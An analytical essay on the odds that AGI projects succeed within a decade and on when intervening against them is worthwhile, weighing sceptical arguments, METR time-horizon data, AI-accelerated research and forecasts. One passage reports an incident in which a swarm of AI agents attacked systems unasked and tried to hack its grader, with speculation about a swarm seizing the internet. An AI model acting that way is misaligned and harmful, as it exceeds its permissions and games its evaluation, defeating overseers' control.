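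Researchers can doubt scaling and still worry about AGI. According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had "always seemed to me to be misplaced". He complained that developers had made no comparable effort to understand what they were building, which is as much a reason for caution as for doubting that they will succeed. Russell also co-chaired the report's chapter on ethics and safety, which takes seriously the possibility that machines more capable than people would take control.

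### Ten conditions multiplied together

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is one of the few arguments that put the chance of AGI below 1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Neither author was hostile to AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who had won prizes for forecasting, was a research engineer at OpenAI.

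By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of a person, and that is already operating at scale. They list ten conditions for reaching it by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The last column here multiplies the probabilities step by step:

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
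|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| People invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
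| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The argument is a strong objection to assuming that an impressive demonstration will lead to a transformed economy. A working AGI might be too expensive to use widely, or a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips. Each of the ten conditions sounds reasonable, and a person who considers only one or two will easily overlook the chance that at least one could fail.

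Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier successes into account. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they warn against treating connected steps as independent and forgetting that there may be several ways to meet the same need.

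Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they have avoided the first mistake, and some of their estimates do reflect this, such as a higher risk of war if one country builds AGI. But the conditions on cost and chips look closely connected. They write that manufacturing will be easy if AGI needs few chips and nearly impossible if it needs a huge number. An AGI that runs for less than $25 an hour probably needs relatively few chips, which should make it much more likely that enough can be made. Similarly, AGIs that learn faster than people could help to design and control robots.

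Raising the probabilities for chips and robots to 80% each lifts the total from 0.40% to 0.93%, so these connections alone needn't bring it above 1%. The total is also very sensitive to the two lowest probabilities. If the probability of meeting the cost condition also rises from 16% to 50%, the total is 2.9%. If the probability for fast learning then rises from 40% to 80%, the total is 5.8%, about fourteen times the original estimate. These replacements are only illustrations, but none of them is extreme.

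The 16% for cost depends partly on how much computing the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and think AGI will probably need within a factor of 10,000 of that. They also estimate that computer hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and will improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. But a commonly used estimate for the brain is about 10^18 operations a second, at least 100 times lower than theirs. If that is closer to the truth, cheap AGI is considerably more likely than they think.

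There may also be more than one way to meet a condition. Fast learning could come from a better algorithm, or from many copies that practise in simulation and share what they learn. If one route had a 40% chance of working and an independent one had 30%, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they worded their steps broadly enough to include alternatives. That is a fair answer if their 40% already covers every route to fast learning, but people usually miss some when they try to imagine the ways a problem could be solved.

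The definition of AGI matters more than any of these adjustments. AGI that does intellectual work needs no robots, and it would still be AGI if it cost more than a person or if there were too few chips to run it everywhere. Without those three conditions, the first two give a 24% chance, which all five risks of derailment reduce only to about 9%. The estimate for the algorithms alone is 60%. The essay's 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI is therefore compatible with a substantial chance that somebody builds AGI by 2043. The chance within ten years would be lower, but the essay gives no reason to put it below 1%.

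An expensive AGI could also be dangerous. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish the dangers of AI doing ordinary work in bulk from the dangers of a single exceptional act, such as designing a virus to attack humanity. They acknowledge that cost is irrelevant to the second kind, since AI would need to carry out such an act only once. They focus on the first kind because they think that is what the contest was about.

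The 0.4% estimate is hard to use as an argument that intervention is needless, because it already includes the effect of intervention. The sixth condition assumes a 30% chance that governments will derail progress through regulation, given that the technical conditions hold. If governments decided not to act because of this estimate, the chance would rise to 0.40% ÷ 0.7, or 0.57%. The increase is small because the other conditions already make the total so low. If those conditions had a combined chance of 50%, the risk of regulation would lower the total from 50% to 35%.

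### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go further than the other sceptics. They accept that the human mind may be a kind of computation, but argue that nobody can create a human-like mind by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They call their main result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer to whom they give every advantage. She has perfect data about human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented.

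Her data are pairs: a situation *s*, which she encodes as a string of *n* zeros and ones, and a behaviour that a person might show in it. She must find a program, no larger than a fixed size *K*, that behaves a little more like a person than random choice would. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, her program *A* has to satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

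The fraction is the success rate of random choice, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that must not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. With two possible behaviours, a program that chose the human-like one 51% of the time would pass. Dr Ingenia also needs only a non-negligible probability of success.

The proof links her task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here someone receives random pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is a single zero or one, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, fast program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows explosively with the size of the problem (on the standard assumption that a large class of hard problems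 has no fast solution). The rest of the argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that succeeds at her task with some non-negligible probability.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour.
3. Run her method on these pairs many times, test the resulting programs on new pairs, and keep the best one.
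4. If it clearly beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If it does not, then almost certainly there is no such program.
5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible. So Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems of the next few decades will at best be "decoys", which look human-like in casual tests and fail in careful ones. They apply the same conclusion to large parts of cognition, such as language and reasoning. Building these separately would not help, they argue, because putting the parts together would also be intractable.

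The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but in the proof its pairs can come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly. Some of these sources have a pattern that no learner could find, as with strong encryption. A method could fail on them and still work very well on human behaviour. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but it does not show that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

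Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The mathematics would be the same if the data were photographs from ImageNet, a standard image dataset, and the behaviours were their labels. The proof would then imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would also rule out learning even to tell dark images from bright ones.

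Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. A learning method can have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks learn easily from photographs because their design suits the structure of images. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that no feasible learning method has biases that suit it.

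One possible way to repair van Rooij and colleagues' argument is to point out that people can carry out complicated algorithms, such as encryption, that nobody could learn from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and a learner that sees their intermediate steps has a much easier task. If the training data also include computer code for the algorithm, the difficulty may disappear. He claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved AGI infeasible, not that he has proved it feasible. AGI also does not have to behave like a person. A chess program can win without making human-like moves, and a program that did a lawyer's work well would be just as useful if its mistakes differed from a lawyer's.

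Landgrebe and Smith argue on different grounds that AGI is mathematically impossible. They say that minds and the environments people live in are complex systems that no model can capture. They add that these environments are non-ergodic, which means roughly that even a very long record of the past may not be representative of the future. Defenders of AGI often cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions. Landgrebe and Smith are right not to be satisfied with these theorems, which don't guarantee that anyone can find the right network from the available data. But their own conclusion holds only if intellectual work depends on a kind of model that machines can never have. People don't have a complete model of an unpredictable world either, yet they do science and run companies.

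## How close are the leading projects, on current evidence?

The best-known measure of progress towards AGI is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in 2025. It measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed.
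2. An AI model attempts each task six times, with tools for writing and running code. Reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not need two hours. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

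*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes and that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the longest horizon would have been nine or ten hours when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts Astra's horizon at about a working week and the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

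These numbers are less precise than they look. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and was using estimates for the others. METR has since added much longer tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes AI's abilities as "getting harder to measure". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was therefore less impressive than it seemed. But the growth since o3 has all been above 30 minutes, so the easier progress below that level cannot explain it.

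A more serious limitation is that most of the tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the result. For the November update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best when success is quick and easy to recognise.

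### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the field in which AI has gone furthest beyond what people had already done. In 2026 OpenAI announced results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory, and other people made discoveries with Anthropic's models. The year's results cover very different subjects:

- Geometry: In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder.
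- Algebra: A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in July that it is very quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up by brute force.
- Optimisation: In November OpenAI released a fast method for linear programming whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. It also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about short paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls these the two big open problems in the field.
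- Number theory: The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, also fell in November to a proof made with AI.
- Topology: In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, according to GeekRadar.

Nobody knew these answers, so the models cannot have copied them from their training data. Four of the six results are disproofs, which may suit AI especially well because a model can try a huge number of possible counterexamples and needs only one that works. But the other two are a general method and a proof. AI can now do some of the most difficult intellectual work. The remaining doubt is whether it can do work that is harder to check.

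### Research tasks inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published in November, is useful here because it covers tasks that researchers actually gave to AI agents, models that can use a computer and carry out a series of steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human help:

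| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users.

In September, in its first report on research acceleration, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system still needed a good deal of supervision, and over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. People also still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

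Other organisations have seen the same weakness. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six leading models some of its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

So a model can have a week-long horizon on METR's tasks and still fail at about half of the jobs that would take an OpenAI researcher an afternoon. This is partly because real tasks often depend on old conversations and unwritten habits, whereas METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one he derives from OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long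 as the one for Google. He says the gap is growing.

Naam is right that nobody should treat METR's horizon as the length of job an AI can do in an office. But OpenAI's figures also show rapid progress. Its agents had a higher success rate on the longer tasks in October (35%) than on tasks half as long in March (23%), so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

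A rough extrapolation gives very different dates depending on the data used. A working year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, METR's horizon would reach 2,000 hours around May 2028. Starting from three hours in October 2026 and doubling every seven months, OpenAI's would reach it around spring 2032. Either trend could break, and a system that can do year-long research projects half the time is not necessarily AGI. But even the slower trend reaches 2,000 hours well before the end of 2036, when the ten-year period for a claim made today ends.

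### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI speeds up its own development, all of these trends could steepen. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

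The public part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

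Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive had already drawn a similar conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. An AI company has an interest in making its products sound powerful, though Amodei was using the claim to argue for slowing down.

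The size of the effect surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

A doubling in the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in what each researcher gets done, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has several steps:

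1. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. Say that compute contributes *c* to the yearly rate of progress and algorithms contribute *s*, for a total of *c* + *s*.
2. To double the total without extra growth in compute, algorithms have to contribute *c* + 2*s*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times as much as before. That comes to 2.5 to 3 times if *c* is between half of *s* and all of it. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
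3. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold increase then needs four to nine times as much labour.
4. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which fits Cotra's figure well. But self-reports are poor evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The square root in the third step is also an assumption, and a different assumption would change the answer a lot.

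More direct measurements point the same way but cover much less. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from a randomly assigned Anthropic model, either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task and no comparison group working without AI. Thomas Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that researchers' output must have more than doubled if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some colleagues disagree.

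Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt reported that the laboratory's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads the laboratory, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

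These statements do not necessarily contradict each other. Each improvement in AI may be harder to find than the last, so a laboratory could need more and more help from AI just to keep the same pace. Anthropic may also have gained more from AI than Google has. AI has probably sped up progress at one leading company by anywhere from a little to threefold. The evidence for the whole field is considerably weaker.

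### Would the process sustain itself?

The strongest version of this idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the current feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He cites the exponentially growing resources developers need to maintain their pace, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and OpenAI's data.

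In a simple model, one unit of AI progress improves research enough to produce *k* further units, with compute held fixed. Those *k* units produce *k*² more, and so on. The total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1, and has no limit if *k* is 1 or more. A loop that must be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself has a *k* between 0.1 and 0.2.

| Further progress from each unit (*k*) | Total progress from one initial unit |
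|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into three stages: better AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. *k* depends on all three. For example, if researchers have plenty of ideas but too little compute to test them, the second stage is weak, and extra AI labour achieves little.

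Naam's essay, published in September, argued partly that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's later assessment weakens that argument. If AI is responsible for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7 times, which in the simple model means a *k* of about 0.4. This is two to four times Naam's value but still well below 1. This crude calculation treats *k* as constant, but *k* could rise as AI takes over the parts of research that people still do, or fall as compute runs short.

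Tom Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the view that a compute shortage would prevent even a doubling of the pace, but not the view that a shortage will become a problem later. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but he is only moderately more confident that a runaway would follow.

AGI does not require a runaway, though people sometimes treat Naam's argument as a reason to doubt near-term AGI. Even with *k* at 0.1, developers can keep buying chips, hiring people and finding better methods, as they did for years when AI contributed almost nothing to its own development. Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" and doubts only a sudden explosion to superintelligence. His argument is a good reason to expect more warning before superintelligence, but it does little to support the claim that near-term AGI projects have no chance.

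### Forecasts and their record

Some of the shortest current forecasts come from DeepMind's founders. In November 2026 Shane Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. Demis Hassabis gives two to three years for a more demanding target, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Benjamin Todd, an economic researcher and writer quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and thinks its model Claude could plausibly do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027.

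The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI that fully automates AI research, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI as one that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The second milestone is close to AGI as defined here, but somewhat more demanding. According to Cotra, METR's findings point to much earlier dates than the project has projected. She writes that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year, though it assumes that the acceleration keeps compounding.

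Larger panels have been much more cautious. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would outperform people at every possible task. That is a higher standard than AGI, and the researchers answered before most of the results in this section, but even they put the chance by 2027 well above zero.

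Forecasters have often underestimated what AI would soon be able to do. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a forecast from early 2026 that the longest METR horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, an estimate already raised in case progress was speeding up. Astra passed that figure by September.

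Forecasts of AGI itself have more often been too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025. Ben Goertzel has also repeatedly predicted AGI too early.

Both patterns make sense if AI improves quickly at whatever people can measure and train it to do, while the arrival of AGI depends on the abilities that improve most slowly. The record is therefore a reason to distrust low probabilities for the next benchmark and not to take Legg's 65% at face value. It gives very little support for putting the chance of AGI within ten years below 1%.

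### Which projects have a real chance?

A near-zero estimate is no longer defensible for frontier developers. Their models solve famous open problems, do week-long programming tasks and complete nearly half of the shorter research jobs they are given. The models still lack judgement, and developers may not fix that for years. But a critic who puts each developer's chance below 1% has to be almost certain that none will fix it by the end of 2036, and the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. If there are six developers, the chance that any of them succeeds would have to be below 6%, however correlated their chances are.

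Fast followers, such as the leading Chinese developers, reproduce frontier results some months later, usually with much less compute. Their chances therefore depend mostly on whether a frontier developer succeeds. If one builds AGI in 2030, a follower has six years to copy it within the period. The leaders could widen their lead if AI speeds up their research, and they are keeping more of their methods secret, as Anthropic's redactions show. But even if the frontier had only a 5% chance of reaching AGI in time, and a particular follower then had a one-in-four chance of catching up, the follower's overall chance would be 1.25%, and both of those inputs are pessimistic. A near-zero estimate is hard to defend for the strongest followers, though it may be right for a weak one that is about to run out of money.

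Start-ups with new methods are harder to judge because most of the evidence here concerns the methods they reject. To succeed, they need the current approach to fall short, their own idea to work, and the large companies not to adopt it first. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new method leads to AGI within ten years and, if one does, a 25% chance that a start-up reaches AGI before a frontier developer adopts the method. If ten start-ups are equally likely to succeed, each has a 0.5% chance. A near-zero estimate is reasonable for a typical start-up of this kind, but much less so for a well-funded company like Yann LeCun's AMI, whose research programme other scientists take seriously.

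A near-zero estimate of the chance of building AGI is still defensible for small teams without large compute, and it is probably correct for nearly all of them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers consume up to $23,000 of agent computing a day. Over 250 working days, that is almost $6 million for one person, excluding the cost of training any model. A small team may still discover something important, but a larger company would probably be the one to turn it into AGI. The main exception is a team that starts from a powerful model somebody else has released. If frontier-level models become freely available, such a team might make the last improvement needed for AGI without paying for the earlier ones.

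## How small must the chance of success be before intervention is needless?

Most small teams still have a near-zero chance of building AGI, but it doesn't follow that acting against them is needless. That also depends on how much is at stake, how well the intervention works, how likely it is to backfire and what else it costs. A simple rule combines these. For a given project and intervention, let

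- *p* be the chance that the project causes a catastrophe,
- *r* the share of that risk the intervention removes,
- *q* the risk of catastrophe the intervention adds by backfiring (*q* and *r* had other meanings in the first section),
- *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and
- *C* the intervention's other costs, in the same units as *L*.

Intervening is worthwhile if

(*p* × *r* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

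If a hopeless start-up has a *p* of 0.1%, an intervention that halves the risk lowers it by 0.05 percentage points. If the intervention also adds 0.1 points, perhaps by drawing a stronger competitor into the field, it does twice as much harm as good, even if it has no other drawbacks. If a leading developer has a *p* of 20%, a much weaker intervention that removes only a tenth of the risk lowers it by 2 points, and the same backfire cancels only a twentieth of that gain.

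Backfire therefore matters most when the projects are hopeless. An intervention can't remove more risk than a project poses, so even one that removed all of this start-up's risk would do net harm if it added more than 0.1 points. But nearly all of the added risk would have to come from somebody else, such as a richer company that takes up AGI because of the publicity, since a hopeless start-up is unlikely to build anything dangerous however careless its staff become. Intervening against a leading developer could also add much more than 0.1 points of risk. A badly designed pause, for example, could add more than 2 points by giving the lead to a much less careful rival.

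Rearranging the rule gives the value of *p* at which an intervention breaks even, which is (*q* + *C*/*L*) ÷ *r*. Here the other costs are one ten-thousandth of the loss:

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even *p* without backfire | Break-even *p* with a backfire of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 11% |

The chance of success below which intervention becomes needless depends on the intervention. A cheap, effective and safe one can be worthwhile against a risk of one in 5,000, while a weak one that might backfire is a mistake even against a risk of 10%.

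### Success and catastrophe

The risk of catastrophe from a project's AGI is *s* × *h*, where *s* is the chance that the project builds AGI and *h* is the chance that its AGI then causes a catastrophe. People often argue as if *s* alone were the risk. A start-up with a 0.5% chance of success and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it succeeds poses a 0.1% risk. So does a laboratory with a 50% chance of success and a 0.2% chance of catastrophe if it succeeds. Someone who refutes the claim that AGI projects have no real chance has shown only that *s* is substantial, and still has to argue about *h*.

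Estimates of *h* depend heavily on what kind of AGI people imagine. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone released an AGI to reshape the world as it saw fit, even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the argument for its safety. But he expected AGI to work more like Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. He thought such "tools" were much safer than "agents", which act on their own conclusions. Developers have since built agents too, including the ones that now do research tasks at OpenAI, so his main reason for optimism has weakened.

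A project can also do great damage without building AGI. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That risk exists even if *s* is zero, though the loss would be far smaller than human extinction.

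### Tiny chances and enormous losses

If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, *L* is about 8 billion lives, and halving a 0.1% risk saves 4 million lives in expectation (the average over all possible outcomes). If *L* also includes everyone who might ever live, the expected loss is enormous for almost any value of *p*.

Supporters of the Singularity Institute told Karnofsky that its goal was so important that a tiny probability of success made it a good investment, even if its arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like. He rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

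Karnofsky had explained his objection a year earlier in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), for which Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics. The idea is to combine any rough estimate with what experience suggests about how much good actions usually do. Suppose the value of actions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody estimates that a particular action has a value of *X*, but so roughly that the error also has a standard deviation of *X*. Each piece of information gets a weight of one divided by its variance (the square of the standard deviation), so experience gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/*X*². The combined value is

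(1 × 0 + (1/*X*²) × *X*) ÷ (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X*/(*X*² + 1).

A claimed value of 1 shrinks to 0.5, 10 to about 0.1, and 1,000 to about 0.001. Above 1, larger claims count for less.

This is a good answer to the mugger, but it is less convincing about new technologies because it assumes that errors grow as fast as claims do and that the value of actions follows a bell curve. On that curve, the chance of an action ten standard deviations better than average is about one in 10^23, which all but rules out extraordinary actions before anyone has looked at the evidence. Yet the eradication of smallpox did vastly more good than most things people do. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula, and he admitted it's hard to justify any particular starting point.

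He also had other reasons for refusing to recommend the institute. He thought its theory of safe AGI would most likely prove irrelevant, and that if it had any effect, it would raise the risk by encouraging people to build agents. In terms of the rule, *r* was close to zero and *q* was larger than *p* × *r*. He still considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause. Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. He had assumed that experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, but had since concluded that no field really had the relevant expertise. Because he had changed his mind about the ordinary evidence, his new position didn't depend on an infinitesimal chance.

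Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", agreed that nobody should donate on the strength of such a chance, but he denied that AGI was a case of it. In a forum comment headed *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, he went through a chain of estimates from a talk on AI risk:

1. There is an 80% chance that people eventually build AI.
2. There is an 80% chance that AI without safeguards would kill us.
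3. There is a 40% chance that we manage to build safeguards.
4. There is a 30% chance that current work is the reason we manage it.

The product is between 7% and 8%, and people start internet companies with odds like that. Another commenter objected that a donor would need to be 30% sure that humanity survives if this organisation gets the money and dies out if it doesn't. Yudkowsky thought that one more dollar always makes a tiny difference to a large effort, so we should judge the chance that the whole effort works. He would not start a long-term project with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, though he sometimes avoided doing things because of dangers that small. The gain in the start-up example, 0.05 percentage points, is also 1 in 2,000.

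Few people who work on AI safety think they are dealing with tiny chances. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that some of them, when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%. They are a poor sample, since someone who put the risk at one in a million would probably have chosen another job. But even much lower estimates can justify precautions. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests one in a million as a cautious threshold, above which we should treat a risk like any other. Pilots train for engine failures, although these cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Astronomers watch for planet-killing asteroids, although the chance of an impact is at most about one in a million per century. A start-up with a *p* of 0.1% is a thousand times above that threshold.

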